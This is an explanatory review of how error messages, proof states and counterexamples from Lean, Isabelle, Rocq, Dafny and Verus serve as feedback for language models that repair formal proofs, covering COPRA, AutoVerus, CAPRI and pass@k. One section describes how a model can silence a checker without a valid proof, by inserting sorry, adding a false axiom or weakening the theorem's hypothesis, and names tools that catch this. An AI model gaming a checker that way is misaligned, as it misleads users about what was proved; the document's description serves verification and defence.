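# Error messages and proof states as feedback for language models that write formal proofs

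## What a proof checker tells a model when a proof fails

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. The writer supplies a statement, which sets out the claim and its assumptions, and a proof text, which argues for the claim. The program then accepts or rejects the proof. Mathematicians use formal proofs to be certain of long arguments, and engineers use them to show that software meets its specification. Writing them is slow. *Baldur* (First et al., 2023), a paper on an early system in which a language model wrote whole proofs, gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof is more than three times as long as the compiler's code.

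Language models can now do much of the work of writing formal proofs, but their first attempts often fail, many of them narrowly. *MathAdv* (2026), which compares failed and successful proofs in the Lean language, describes proofs that start from a sensible mathematical idea and look like valid code but fail because of a missing step, an unsuitable command or a lemma that does not exist. Such a proof may need only a small change, and the checker's reply gives some information about where to make it.

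In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a user can build a proof from tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones or close it. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* defines a proof state as an ordered sequence of goals, each with the assumptions available for it. A tactic either succeeds, leaving zero or more new goals, or fails because it can make no progress. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean uses the tactics to build a full proof object, which a core program called the kernel checks separately. A bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message, but it should not make Lean accept an invalid proof.

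A program verifier such as Dafny or Verus checks code against a specification of what it must do. The programmer writes both, along with annotations such as loop invariants (facts that hold on every pass through a loop). The verifier turns these into logical conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover such as Z3, which may prove a condition, refute it, run out of time or return "unknown". The programmer sees an assertion that the tool could not verify, rather than goals to step through, and has to work out whether the code is wrong, an annotation is missing or the solver needed more guidance.

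### One false step, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a model writes this short Lean proof:

```lean
theorem shift (a : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ a) : a - 2 + 1 ≤ a := by
  have key : a - 2 + 1 = a - 1 := by omega
  omega
```

The first line states that a − 2 + 1 is at most a for every natural number a that is at least 1, which is true. The second line tries to prove the intermediate equation a − 2 + 1 = a − 1 using `omega`, Lean's tactic for linear arithmetic, and the third line finishes the proof with the same tactic. The equation holds in ordinary algebra, but it fails here at a = 1 because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero. Xu (2025), in *An edge case for (a - b : ℕ) in omega?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, gives 3 − 5 = 0 as an example and points out that the equation does not hold in general for this reason.

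| Kind of feedback | Its content for this proof |
|---|---|
| Accept/reject signal | Rejected |
| Location | The word `omega` on line 2 |
| Error text | `omega` could not prove the goal, perhaps with constraints that a counterexample might satisfy |
| Open goal with hypotheses | Given a natural number a and `h : 1 ≤ a`, prove `a - 2 + 1 = a - 1` |
| Counterexample | a = 1, which makes the left side 1 and the right side 0 |

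With only the accept/reject signal, the model has to guess whether the theorem is false, the approach hopeless or a name misspelt. The location narrows the search to line 2. It settles nothing about line 3, because Lean carries on past the error as though line 2 had succeeded. (As it happens, line 3 needs no help, and deleting line 2 gives a correct proof.)

A proof checker usually reports an error's location and text together. Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, a page in Lean's package index, documents a program that lets other software send code to Lean and read the reply. Each message in the reply has a severity, a start and end position, and a text. In one sample, the text reports a type mismatch because the proof establishes f = f where a proof of f = 2 was required. A model can use this message because it includes both the statement proved and the statement required.

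The text from `omega` is a weaker guide. In Li (2025), *Error message from omega*, a question from another Lean user, the tactic failed on the true claim that 1 ≤ 2ⁿ and printed "a possible counterexample" in which 2ⁿ is at most 0. This led Li to think the theorem was false. A reply in the thread explained that `omega` cannot handle powers with a variable in them. The tactic `decide`, by contrast, can prove that a claim is false. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* shows this with the false claim 1 ≠ 1, where the error message is that `decide` proved the proposition false. A model therefore has to treat a message that a claim is false as conclusive when it comes from `decide` but close to worthless when it comes from `omega`.

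The open goal also shows the hypotheses. On request, the Lean program just described can return every tactic in a file with the goal it was applied to. For line 2, this shows `1 ≤ a` next to a subtraction of 2, so a reader who knows about truncated subtraction can see that the equation needs `2 ≤ a`. The goal matters more in a longer proof, where the text alone may not show how earlier tactics have changed the claim. Its importance also depends on the language. First and colleagues argue that Isabelle's declarative style is readable without the intermediate states, while Coq proofs are typically hard to follow unless the reader runs the proof assistant to see them.

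A counterexample shows that no tactic can prove the equation. Some tools search for counterexamples by testing. Reservoir's *Plausible* describes a Lean package that tests a claim on generated values. Given the false claim that two arrays of equal size are equal, the package prints one array containing 0 and another containing 1. A model should not conclude from a counterexample to an intermediate step that the theorem is false. In the proof above, a = 1 refutes line 2 but not line 1.

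### The repair loop and its two rivals

In the basic loop, the model generates a proof, the checker tests it, the surrounding software puts the checker's reply into a new prompt, and the model tries again. First and colleagues built an early version for Isabelle. One model wrote a proof from the theorem statement alone. If Isabelle rejected it, a second model, trained for repair, received the statement, the failed proof and the error message, and wrote a new proof. In their worked example, the first model attempted an induction without first separating finite sets from infinite ones. Isabelle returned the error "Unable to figure out induct rule" with the command and line number.

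Recent systems go through many rounds of repair instead of one. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model edits a Lean file and gets back errors and open goals after every edit. If a validator rejects the submitted file, the model continues from a summary of its progress and failed approaches, until the validator accepts a proof or the budget runs out. The longest successful runs reached 1,123 rounds of summarizing and 95 hours of active work.

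The simplest alternative to repairing a failed proof is to discard it and have the model try again from the theorem alone. Generating many such attempts, called resampling, requires only the checker's accept/reject signal. The attempts can run in parallel, their prompts stay short, and a bad idea in one cannot influence the next. The drawback is that resampling also discards everything the model got right in the failed proof.

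The other rival approach is older and uses the checker's output before anything has gone wrong. In step-by-step proving, the model receives the proof state, proposes one tactic, receives the new state, and repeats, usually with a search procedure choosing which branch to extend. Reservoir's Lean program has a mode for this. In its example, the task is to construct a natural number. The tactic `apply Int.natAbs` constructs it as the absolute value of an integer, so the program returns a new goal, which is to supply that integer. The tactic `exact -37` supplies one, and the program returns an empty list of goals, which means the construction is finished.

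Step-by-step proving keeps the model from building on an early mistake, but the checker has to run after every step. First and colleagues saw this as an engineering burden, since large models run on specialized hardware and proof assistants on ordinary processors. Their model, which generates whole proofs, proved 47.9% of 6,336 Isabelle theorems without repair, against 39.0% for earlier search-based methods. Thor, which combined a learned model and search with Isabelle's automatic prover, still proved more on its own, at 57.0%. The distinction between step-by-step and whole-proof methods has since become less clear, because an agent that gets errors and goals after each edit uses some of both.

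### Counting attempts: pass@k

Comparing these methods requires a measure of success that accounts for the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, which *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) defines as the probability of at least one verified proof within k attempts, averaged across problems.

For a single problem and independent attempts the calculation is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

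pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 56% after 16 attempts and 96% after 64. This improvement requires no feedback beyond the accept/reject signal. A repair system that uses many attempts has to beat these rates with the same number of attempts before its success can be credited to repair.

The formula applies to each problem separately, and putting the average success rate into it gives the wrong answer. Take two problems, one with p = 0.10 and one that the model can never solve. The average rate is again 0.05, but pass@64 is now about 50%, because only the first problem contributes. The formula also doesn't apply to a repair loop, where the second attempt depends on the first and p changes from one try to the next, so researchers have to run the loop and count its successes.

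Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one attempt. Moalla and colleagues give two examples from PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. One attempt by the system Goedel-Architect may include up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, and one attempt by AxProverBase may include 50 rounds of work. Each system's paper reports its result as pass@1. Two systems with the same k in pass@k can therefore use vastly different amounts of computation, so a score means little without its budget in tokens or money.

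### Why acceptance needs its own check

A loop that stops when the checker reports no errors can stop before the model has a valid proof. The model can easily make the errors in the example disappear. It can replace the first `omega` with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Reservoir's sample output shows that Lean then issues a warning, "declaration uses 'sorry'", but no error. (`admit` is a similar placeholder, and `assume` lets a program verifier take a condition for granted.) The model can also declare the false equation as an axiom, for all a, and cite it on line 2. Lean accepts this too, although the axiom gives 1 = 0 at a = 0, and anything follows from that.

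The third way is harder to spot. If the model changes the hypothesis on line 1 from `1 ≤ a` to `2 ≤ a`, the equation on line 2 becomes true and the file compiles without a warning. The proof is valid, but it proves a weaker theorem than the one the user asked for, since it no longer covers a = 1.

None of this requires an intention to cheat, since a model told to remove errors may simply hit on an edit that removes them. The Lean Language Reference nonetheless puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, along with code designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The weakest, confirming that the file builds without errors or warnings, catches an explicit `sorry` in the theorem itself. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem rests on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Three standard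 axioms are harmless, but `sorryAx` in the list means that the proof, or one it depends on, is unfinished. The tool lean4checker then replays the stored proofs through the kernel to catch code that got past it the first time.

These checks cover placeholders and axioms. Catching the altered hypothesis requires a comparison with the original statement, which SafeVerify does. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool takes two compiled files, a target containing the original statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the model's submission. It replays both through the kernel, then checks that every declaration in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and that definitions which were already complete have not changed. It also rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. In the example, the edited hypothesis would produce "theorem type mismatch",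 and the `sorry` or the invented axiom would produce "uses disallowed axioms".

According to its documentation, SafeVerify does not guard against code that tampers with the file system during compilation, so the documentation recommends compiling in a sandbox. Comparator, the highest level of checking in the Lean reference, includes the sandbox. Its configuration, as shown on Reservoir, specifies a trusted challenge file, a solution file, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms, and can turn on a second, independently written checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* reports a kernel bug, now fixed, that let malicious code prove false statements even under Comparator.

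A validator can run during the feedback loop as well as at its end. Moalla and colleagues' system sends every submission to a validator and uses any rejection as feedback for the next round. No validator can check whether the original statement expresses what its author meant. The same system disproved several published formal conjectures that turned out to be mistranslations, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis.

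### Two questions about the same message

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's fresh attempts at a theorem succeed 5% of the time. After a failed attempt, a repair succeeds 2% of the time if the model sees only the failed proof, and 4% if it also sees the error message. The message doubles the chance of a successful repair, but a fresh attempt is still more likely to succeed, and its prompt is probably shorter and takes less compute to process.

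Comparing repair with and without the error message shows whether the message helps a model repair a failed proof. Comparing repair with fresh attempts at the same budget shows whether repair is the better use of that budget, but if repair has no advantage, the message may still have helped. Li and Li tested two frozen models in Lean and found that error messages helped one of them repair its failed proofs, although repair showed no advantage over fresh attempts for either model.

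## Reading errors and open goals from Lean, Isabelle and Rocq

A language model cannot replace the proof assistant by predicting whether it will accept a proof. *MathAdv* tested language models on "junk theorems", which are misleading Lean snippets that compile. The models could often explain what the code meant but wrongly predicted that Lean would reject it. A repair loop therefore has to run the proof assistant on every attempt. The software connecting the model to the proof assistant determines which errors and goals the model receives, and how quickly.

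### Connecting a program to each proof assistant

Systems that write whole Lean proofs usually connect to Lean through the read-eval-print loop (REPL) documented on Reservoir. Python software can call the REPL through the LeanInteract package. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) used both to record the error message, failing line and goal state for each of about 260,000 faulty proofs.

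An agent that edits a file can instead use Lean's language server, the process that underlines errors in a code editor. *Lean LSP* connects such agents to the server and provides errors, goal states, documentation and library search tools. Programs that search for proofs need finer control over single tactics. *Pantograph* (2024) describes a tool that runs a tactic through Lean's own evaluation function, supports tree search and extracts compiler information that users normally see only in the editor.

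Isabelle is harder to connect. Its standard server checks whole theories (Isabelle's name for source files), and according to *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) it has no command to run a single step or return the goal at a point in a proof. It also can't call Sledgehammer, which sends a goal to external automatic provers. Isabelle also has a language server, but the standard version can't return the output at a given position or cancel a running check. The developers of Isabelle-MCP, a connector for agents, first patched Isabelle to add these functions and later shipped their own copy of the server, which works with only one Isabelle release. According to PyPI's *Isabelle-MCP* page, the agent edits theory files on disk, then calls tools to evaluate them and query the proof state.

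*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) introduces a REPL for Isabelle that runs one proof step at a time. It can also copy a proof state and restore it later, so a search can go back to an earlier point and try a different step.

Programs communicate with Rocq through interfaces such as SerAPI and the language server coq-lsp. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that executes a Rocq tactic and returns the goal the tactic acted on, any error message and a list of new goals. An error leaves the existing goals unchanged.

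The waiting time varies widely. Most Lean proofs depend on Mathlib, the main mathematics library, which takes a while to load, so the REPL lets a program load it once and check later code without reloading it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* describes a theory in the Isabelle proofs of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, where a single proof step takes more than a minute. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, lists long build times among the problems of using a language model to formalize topology in Isabelle. Sun and colleagues' Rocq system calls an automatic prover, CoqHammer, before it asks the model for a tactic. Each call can take up to 25 seconds and each theorem up to 25 rounds, so CoqHammer alone can take over ten minutes per theorem.

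### Common Lean failures and the edits they suggest

*OProver* (2026) trains a model to revise Lean proofs using Lean's feedback, which includes syntax errors, type mismatches, unknown identifiers, tactic failures and unsolved goals. It gives the model the raw text instead of an error category, on the grounds that a category would lose details the model needs for a targeted edit. Some failures produce more useful detail than others. The messages below are typical, though their wording varies with the version of Lean.

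| Failure | Message, shortened | Edit it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown identifier | `unknown identifier 'even_sq_of_even'` | Find the right name, or prove the fact |
| Type mismatch | `h` has type `a < b` but is expected to have type `a ≤ b` | Replace `h` with `Nat.le_of_lt h` |
| Unsolved goals | `unsolved goals ... ⊢ p` | Add a proof of `p` |
| Failed rewrite | `did not find instance of the pattern in the target expression x % 2` | Change the goal so that it contains `x % 2`, or use another equation |
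| `linarith` fails | `linarith failed to find a contradiction` | Supply a missing fact, or change tactic |
| `omega` fails | `omega could not prove the goal` | Supply a missing fact, or change tactic |
| Timeout | `maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached` | Raise the limit, or break up the step |

A type mismatch is the easiest of these errors to act on, since the model only has to derive the expected fact from the one it supplied, here with the lemma that turns a < b into a ≤ b. An unsolved goal also shows exactly what is missing, but Lean places the error at the start of the proof block, which may be many lines above where the missing step belongs.

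An "unknown identifier" error shows which name is wrong, but finding the right one usually takes a library search. The error from a failed rewrite is less specific. The tactic `rw` uses an equation to replace one expression with another, and it fails if the goal doesn't contain the first expression. The model may have chosen the wrong equation, or it may need another step first to bring that expression into the goal.

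Error messages from `linarith` and `omega` mostly report that the tactic failed to find a proof. `linarith` assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction using linear arithmetic. It cannot prove x·y ≥ 0 from x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, because the goal contains a product. The model can fix this by supplying `mul_nonneg`, the lemma that a product of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. But `linarith` reports the same failure when the goal is false, and then no extra lemma will help. *MathAdv* describes another case, in which a model needed a different method because it had used a linear-arithmetic command on a claim that required reasoning about divisibility.

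Lean's timeout message includes a suggestion to raise the limit on heartbeats, a machine-independent measure of work. This helps if the step was sound but slow. If the tactic was looping, a higher limit only delays the next failure.

*MathAdv* returned Lean's errors to models for up to three turns. This feedback was most effective at fixing local syntax and elaboration errors (elaboration is the step in which Lean works out the full meaning of the code). After that, the failures were often unsolved goals, wrongly applied theorems and type mismatches. Even a precise message may not help much with these, because the fault can lie in the proof strategy rather than in the line that Lean marks.

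### When the message points to the wrong place

One mistake can produce several errors, as in this proof:

```lean
theorem both (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) :
    a + a = b + b ∧ b + b = a + a := by
  have kye : a + a = b + b := by rw [h]
  constructor
  · exact key
  · exact key.symm
```

The proof names its intermediate fact `kye` by mistake, then refers to it twice as `key`. Lean reports errors on the last two lines and none on the line with the typo. A model that treated the errors as separate faults might search the library for two missing lemmas. Forgetting to import Mathlib causes the same problem on a larger scale, with errors wherever the proof uses it.

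Lean can also report too few errors, because in a plain sequence of tactics it stops at the first one that fails. Wang and colleagues created some of their faulty proofs by replacing one to three tactics in a correct proof with similar ones. They then asked a language model to explain the failures and warned it that the compiler error might reflect only the first mistake. A model can therefore make a correct repair and get a new error, so the number of errors is a poor measure of how close a proof is to working.

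Lean sometimes marks a correct line because of an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues also replaced single lemmas with related ones with slightly different assumptions or conclusions, and the resulting error could appear much later in the proof. If Lean accepts the wrong lemma and it leaves an unsuitable goal, a later tactic that was right for the original goal will fail.

Changes to the library cause a different kind of confusion, because a model's knowledge can be out of date. In 2024, Mathlib's maintainers deprecated the lemma `le_div_iff` in favour of `le_div_iff₀`. While a deprecated name is still in the library, Lean accepts it and prints a warning that gives the new name, but the model doesn't see this warning if the software passes on only errors. Once the maintainers delete the old name, a proof that uses it gets an unknown-identifier error, just as it would for a lemma that never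 existed. The model should look up the new name if the lemma was renamed, but if it invented the lemma, it may have to prove the fact itself or find another approach.

### COPRA: proof states and failed tactics in the prompt

*An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) introduced COPRA, which used GPT-4-turbo to write proofs step by step, without training the model further. Each prompt contains the current goals and hypotheses, the steps so far, the result of the last tactic and the tactics that have already failed at this proof state. The model replies with one tactic, which COPRA runs in Lean or Coq.

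If a tactic causes an error or makes no progress, COPRA adds it to the list of failures for that state and queries the model again. Otherwise it continues from the new state until no goals remain. After a set number of unsuccessful queries at one state, it returns to the previous state, so the search is depth-first.

COPRA detects lack of progress by comparing each new proof state with the earlier states on the current path. It rejects the new state if it still contains every goal of an earlier state, with no additional hypotheses for any of them. This rules out loops of tactics that make no progress. In 2026, *MathAdv* still found such loops in some failed proofs, which repeated the same command many times without changing what remained to be proved.

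Thakur and colleagues show the process on a small theorem in Lean 3, the version before the current one. It states that if x is even, so is x·x, or in Lean's notation that `x % 2 = 0` implies `x * x % 2 = 0`. After the hypothesis `h : x % 2 = 0` is in place, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The model proposes `rw h`, to replace `x % 2` with 0. Lean rejects it because the goal doesn't contain `x % 2`.
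2. The model tries a library lemma, `nat.mul_mod_right`. Lean cannot match the goal to the lemma's conclusion, which has the form `m * n % m = 0`.
3. The model proposes `rw nat.mul_mod`, which changes the goal to `x % 2 * (x % 2) % 2 = 0`.
4. The model proposes `rw h` again. This time it works, because the goal now contains `x % 2`.

The same tactic fails at step 1 and succeeds at step 4, so each proof state needs its own list of failed tactics. A single list for the whole proof would have ruled out the correct final tactic.

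The main evaluation used the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark made up mostly of school and competition mathematics.

| Method, all with GPT-4-turbo | Limit on model queries | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| One whole proof | 1 | 13.52% |
| Repeated whole proofs | Matched to COPRA's use | 15.98% |
| COPRA without backtracking | 60 | 24.59% |
| COPRA | 60 | 26.63% |
| COPRA with lemma retrieval | 60 | 29.09% |
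| COPRA with retrieval and informal proofs | 60 | 29.92% |
| COPRA with retrieval and informal proofs | 100 | 30.74% |

The relevant baseline for COPRA is repeated sampling of whole proofs, because Thakur and colleagues gave that method as many queries on each theorem as COPRA had used. COPRA beat it by more than ten percentage points. They take this as evidence that the state information helped, but the comparison changed several things at once. COPRA gave the model goals, error messages and a list of failures, filtered out unproductive tactics and asked for one tactic at a time. None of the ablations removed only the error text. They did test backtracking separately, and it accounted for only about five problems.

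These results are now mainly of historical interest. *OProver* reports solving 93.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts, using a model trained specifically for Lean 4.

### RECENT-PROVER: accepted tactics that lead nowhere

COPRA's progress rule does not catch a tactic that replaces the goal with a harder or false one. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a lemma from CompCert, the verified C compiler, about data items laid end to end in memory. Under the lemma, a list l₁ followed by a list l₂ is correctly aligned at position pos exactly when l₁ is aligned at pos and l₂ is aligned at pos plus the size of l₁.

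A model began the proof with `intros l1 l2 pos`, which fixes all three variables, and then used induction on `l1`. In the inductive step, the goal was about the rest of the list, which starts at `pos` plus the first item's size. The inductive hypothesis covered only lists starting at `pos`, so the model couldn't use it. If the model had started the induction before fixing `pos`, the hypothesis would have held at every position. Rocq reported no error because each tactic was valid, though together they made the proof harder.

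RECENT-PROVER, Sun and colleagues' system, has the model review some tactics in addition to Rocq's checks. It reviews only tactics that can split a goal or make it unprovable, such as `apply`, `assert` and `induction`, because reviewing every tactic would take too much computation. The model judges whether any new goal might have a counterexample. For an induction, it also judges whether the variable is suitable and the hypothesis general enough.

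If the model rejects a tactic, RECENT-PROVER undoes the whole sequence back to the last safe point. The CompCert example needed this because the model was reviewing `induction`, but the mistake was the earlier `intros`. The system then adds the original goal, the sequence of tactics and the model's explanation to its records and includes them in the next prompt. In the example, the model explained that the induction lacked generalization, and the next attempt proved the lemma. When Rocq rejects a tactic, its error message replaces the model's explanation.

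Sun and colleagues tested the review step on 200 theorems from real Rocq projects, using OpenAI's o4-mini. With lemmas retrieved by ordinary text similarity, review raised the number of theorems proved from 118 to 130 and the average tokens used per theorem from 30,000 to 45,500. With a more elaborate retrieval method based on proof plans, it raised the number proved from 128 to 138 and the average tokens from 58,500 to 66,700. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra computation. Review still looks like a reasonable use of that computation, since plan-based retrieval without review proved two fewer theorems than ordinary retrieval with review and used more tokens.

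The reviewer is the same model that wrote the tactics, so it can reject a good step or approve a bad one. Rocq checks only whether a step is legal, so the reviewer's approval still adds information that Rocq's acceptance doesn't provide.

### Feedback in recent Isabelle systems

A tactic can close its goal while the theory containing it still fails to check. *PROMISE* (2026), an Isabelle system tested on 223 theorems from the seL4 proofs, counts a theorem as solved only if the proof closes the local goal and the whole theory then passes Isabelle's check.

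*IsabeLLM* (2026), built to help verify consensus protocols, has a fairly typical repair prompt. After a failed build, the model receives the current proof state, the line that failed, the error message and a record of earlier errors, followed by similar proofs from a database. Most of the model's proofs need this step because they trigger at least one error when first inserted into the theory. *IsabeLLM* gives the feedback to a general model, whereas *Baldur* uses one trained for repair.

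Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of such feedback in *CAPRI*. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve broken proofs from four Isabelle projects. Six were real failures from the projects' history, and the other six were working proofs whose text they had removed. The model tried each task three times under each condition, for 36 runs per condition. A run counted as a success only if Isabelle accepted the result and a separate program confirmed that the model had changed nothing outside the permitted part of the file.

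With a single attempt and no error message, the model repaired 22 of 36, compared with 24 when the prompt included Isabelle's initial error message. Four runs improved and two got worse, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.69). The runs with the error message also took place later, so the hosted model may have changed in between.

The task-by-task results make the message look even less useful. On the six historical failures, the model succeeded in 10 of 18 runs in each condition. Both additional successes came from tasks where the proof text was missing, so the error message could hardly have helped the model find an error in the reasoning. Still, with only twelve tasks, the experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit. The message was also about the old proof, which a capable model may simply replace.

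Allowing up to four attempts, with a new error message after each failure, made a much larger difference. The model repaired 31 of 36 when the first prompt included the initial error and 32 when it did not. It failed one historical task, about renaming events in a set of rules, in all six single-attempt runs but succeeded in five of the six runs that allowed several attempts.

Woodcock and colleagues point out that these runs combine feedback with extra attempts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The extra attempts could explain much of the gain. Without error messages, at least one of the three single attempts succeeded on 10 of the 12 tasks (83%). Of the runs with error messages throughout and up to four attempts, 86% succeeded.

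## Repairing failed assertions and invariants in Dafny and Verus

When Dafny or Verus rejects a program, the condition that the SMT solver failed to prove may be false because the program has a bug or an annotation is wrong. It may also be true but too hard for the solver to prove without a hint. The error message is often the same in all three cases.

The following Dafny method adds the numbers from 1 to n:

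```dafny
method SumTo(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  var i: nat := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, the fact that must hold when the method returns. The code is correct and the invariant is true, but Dafny cannot prove the postcondition. Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Laurel*, reproduce Dafny's wording for this kind of failure, which here would give:

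```
Error: a postcondition could not be proved on this return path
```

The rest of the message points to the `ensures` line as the condition that failed.

Dafny checks that the invariant holds before the first pass of a loop and that every pass preserves it, rather than working through the passes one by one. After the loop, it can assume only two things about `i` and `s`, that the invariant holds and that the loop condition is false, so 2s = i(i + 1) and i ≥ n. These facts allow n = 1, i = 2 and s = 3, where 2s is 6 but the postcondition requires 2. No run of the method reaches this state, because `i` goes up by one at a time and stops at n, but the annotations don't rule it out. Adding `invariant i <= n` rules it out, because i ≤ n and i ≥ n together give i = n after the loop, and the postcondition follows.

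The message doesn't indicate that a bound is missing. Dafny would report the same error if the method had a suitable bound on `i` but a bug in the loop condition, such as `i <= n`, which makes the loop add n + 1 as well. It would also do so if the code were right but the programmer had mistyped the postcondition as `n * (n - 1)`. A model given only this message has to choose whether to change the code, the specification or the proof annotations. ExVerus, a later system for Verus, uses counterexamples like the one above to guide repair.

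Most repair systems assume that the code and specification are right and let the model change only the proof annotations. This stops the model from weakening the specification to get rid of an error, but it leaves the system stuck when the specification is wrong. *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in the memory manager of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust. The paper's system repeatedly failed to prove that an operation that skips part of a page table preserved the design's invariants, because the specification allowed the operation in two situations where it should have been forbidden. A human expert added the two missing conditions.

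When the condition is true, the usual hint is an assertion, which the solver must prove first and can then use to prove what follows. Mugnier and colleagues give the example of a lemma stating that the set of elements in a sequence is never larger than the sequence. The proof is by induction, and the solver fails until the programmer asserts something obvious to a person: the set for the whole sequence is the set for all but the last element, with the last element added. Verus needs such hints especially often because its designers turned off many facts about sequences and sets by default to keep the solver fast.

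### AutoVerus: a repair agent for each type of error

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVerus*, describe an early system for Verus, built mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It takes a Rust function with its specification and adds the proof annotations. GPT-4o first writes five versions of the loop invariants, which AutoVerus ranks by Verus's results and tries to merge. Four further prompts then look for common omissions, such as an invariant that gives the length of an array. If the proof still fails, AutoVerus starts a repair loop:

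1. Run Verus on the best proof so far and collect the errors.
2. Select one error. Type errors come first, then out-of-bounds indexes and arithmetic overflow, then invariants that are false before the loop starts. The rest follow in the order Verus reports them.
3. Call the repair agent for that type of error. Its prompt contains the program, the error with the code it refers to, and instructions from experienced Verus users on how to fix such errors. The agent returns three candidates, or five if the last attempt at this error failed.
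4. Check the candidates in turn, and stop if one verifies completely. Discard any that changes the code or specification, uses a placeholder or fails to compile. Keep the first one that improves the score, or that reduces the number of errors of the selected type without lowering the number of verified functions.
5. Repeat, up to ten times. If an assertion still fails after three attempts, use a more elaborate agent. If an error survives five attempts, delete the annotation that caused it.

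The score in step 4 counts the functions that Verus verified (treating each loop as a function) and uses the number of errors to break ties. AutoVerus needs such a score because Verus has no goals that shrink as a proof advances.

The order in step 2 matters because one error can hide others. Once Verus finds a possible overflow or a bad index in an expression, it stops trying to prove anything that involves that expression. Fixing one error can therefore raise the total number of errors, so step 4 does not require the total to fall.

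Yang and colleagues trace AutoVerus's repairs to a function that returns the first n Fibonacci numbers. Verus first reported one error, in an invariant stating that the list always has length n. This is false before the loop, when the list holds only two numbers, and the agent correctly deleted the invariant. Verus then reported two new errors, a possible overflow in the addition and an invariant that it could not prove the loop preserved. The agent addressed the overflow first by asserting that the sum fits in 32 bits, and it supported the assertion with a new lemma that the Fibonacci sequence never decreases. This cleared both errors, but Verus could not yet prove the lemma, and fixing that took three more iterations. A rule that accepted only repairs that reduce the number of errors would have rejected the deletion of the false invariant.

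AutoVerus covers eight types of error:

| Type of error | Times AutoVerus called the agent | Calls that reduced errors of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion fails | 310 | 46.8% |
| Invariant false before the loop | 131 | 64.1% |
| Invariant not preserved by the loop | 85 | 91.8% |
| Arithmetic overflow or underflow | 73 | 42.5% |
| Postcondition fails | 26 | 69.2% |
| Vector index out of bounds | 8 | 50.0% |
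| Precondition fails | 0 | – |
| Type mismatch | None; a fixed rule adds the type conversion | – |

The more elaborate assertion agent accounted for another 16 calls, and a general agent, which handles errors outside these types, accounted for only 8. The success rates are based on a loose standard, since an agent can reduce the errors of one type by deleting an annotation or causing an error of another type.

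AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 small verification tasks, with up to three runs per task. Repeated sampling from GPT-4o proved 67, with ten minutes per task and a prompt that summarized the instructions for AutoVerus's agents. The gap remained when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same time or the same number of model calls. AutoVerus needed a limit of 22 seconds per task to prove 67 tasks, while repeated sampling needed 458 seconds.

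Much of this gap arose before repair. AutoVerus proved 100 of its 137 successful tasks before the repair loop began, including all 38 from Diffy, a set of array programs with several loops each. Repeated sampling proved only five of those 38. The 78 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, show more clearly what repair added. AutoVerus had proved 40 of them before repair, slightly fewer than the 43 proved by repeated sampling, and repair raised its total to 68.

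Repair proved 37 tasks in all, though five of these needed no repair by the model. Those five only required turning on a Verus setting that lets the solver use facts from outside a loop when it checks the loop body.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the specialized agents were necessary. They gave the unfinished proofs of the same 37 tasks, with the easier Verus setting already applied, to one general debugging agent, which received the whole error report and chose which error to fix. With the same limits on runs and iterations, it proved 17 of them. The comparison favours the specialized agents, because it includes only tasks they had already solved and leaves out any that only the general agent could have solved. The result supports expert instructions and a fixed order of repair, but it does not show how much the error messages contributed, because both versions received them.

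Verus's output was also useful when no model read it. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the best candidate instead of ranking candidates by Verus's results, AutoVerus lost 12 of the 100 tasks it had solved before the repair loop. Another 16 successes depended on Houdini, an older algorithm that searches a failed set of annotations for a subset that verifies. Houdini can repair a proof in which the model wrote every necessary annotation along with a few false ones.

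### KVerus: looking up the rule behind the error

AutoVerus's instructions are fixed, but Verus keeps changing. KVerus, a system by Liu and colleagues, instead looks up guidance in a database built from the current Verus documentation. When a proof fails, KVerus classifies the error by its text and location, retrieves the relevant documentation, and adds it to the repair prompt along with the failed code and error message.

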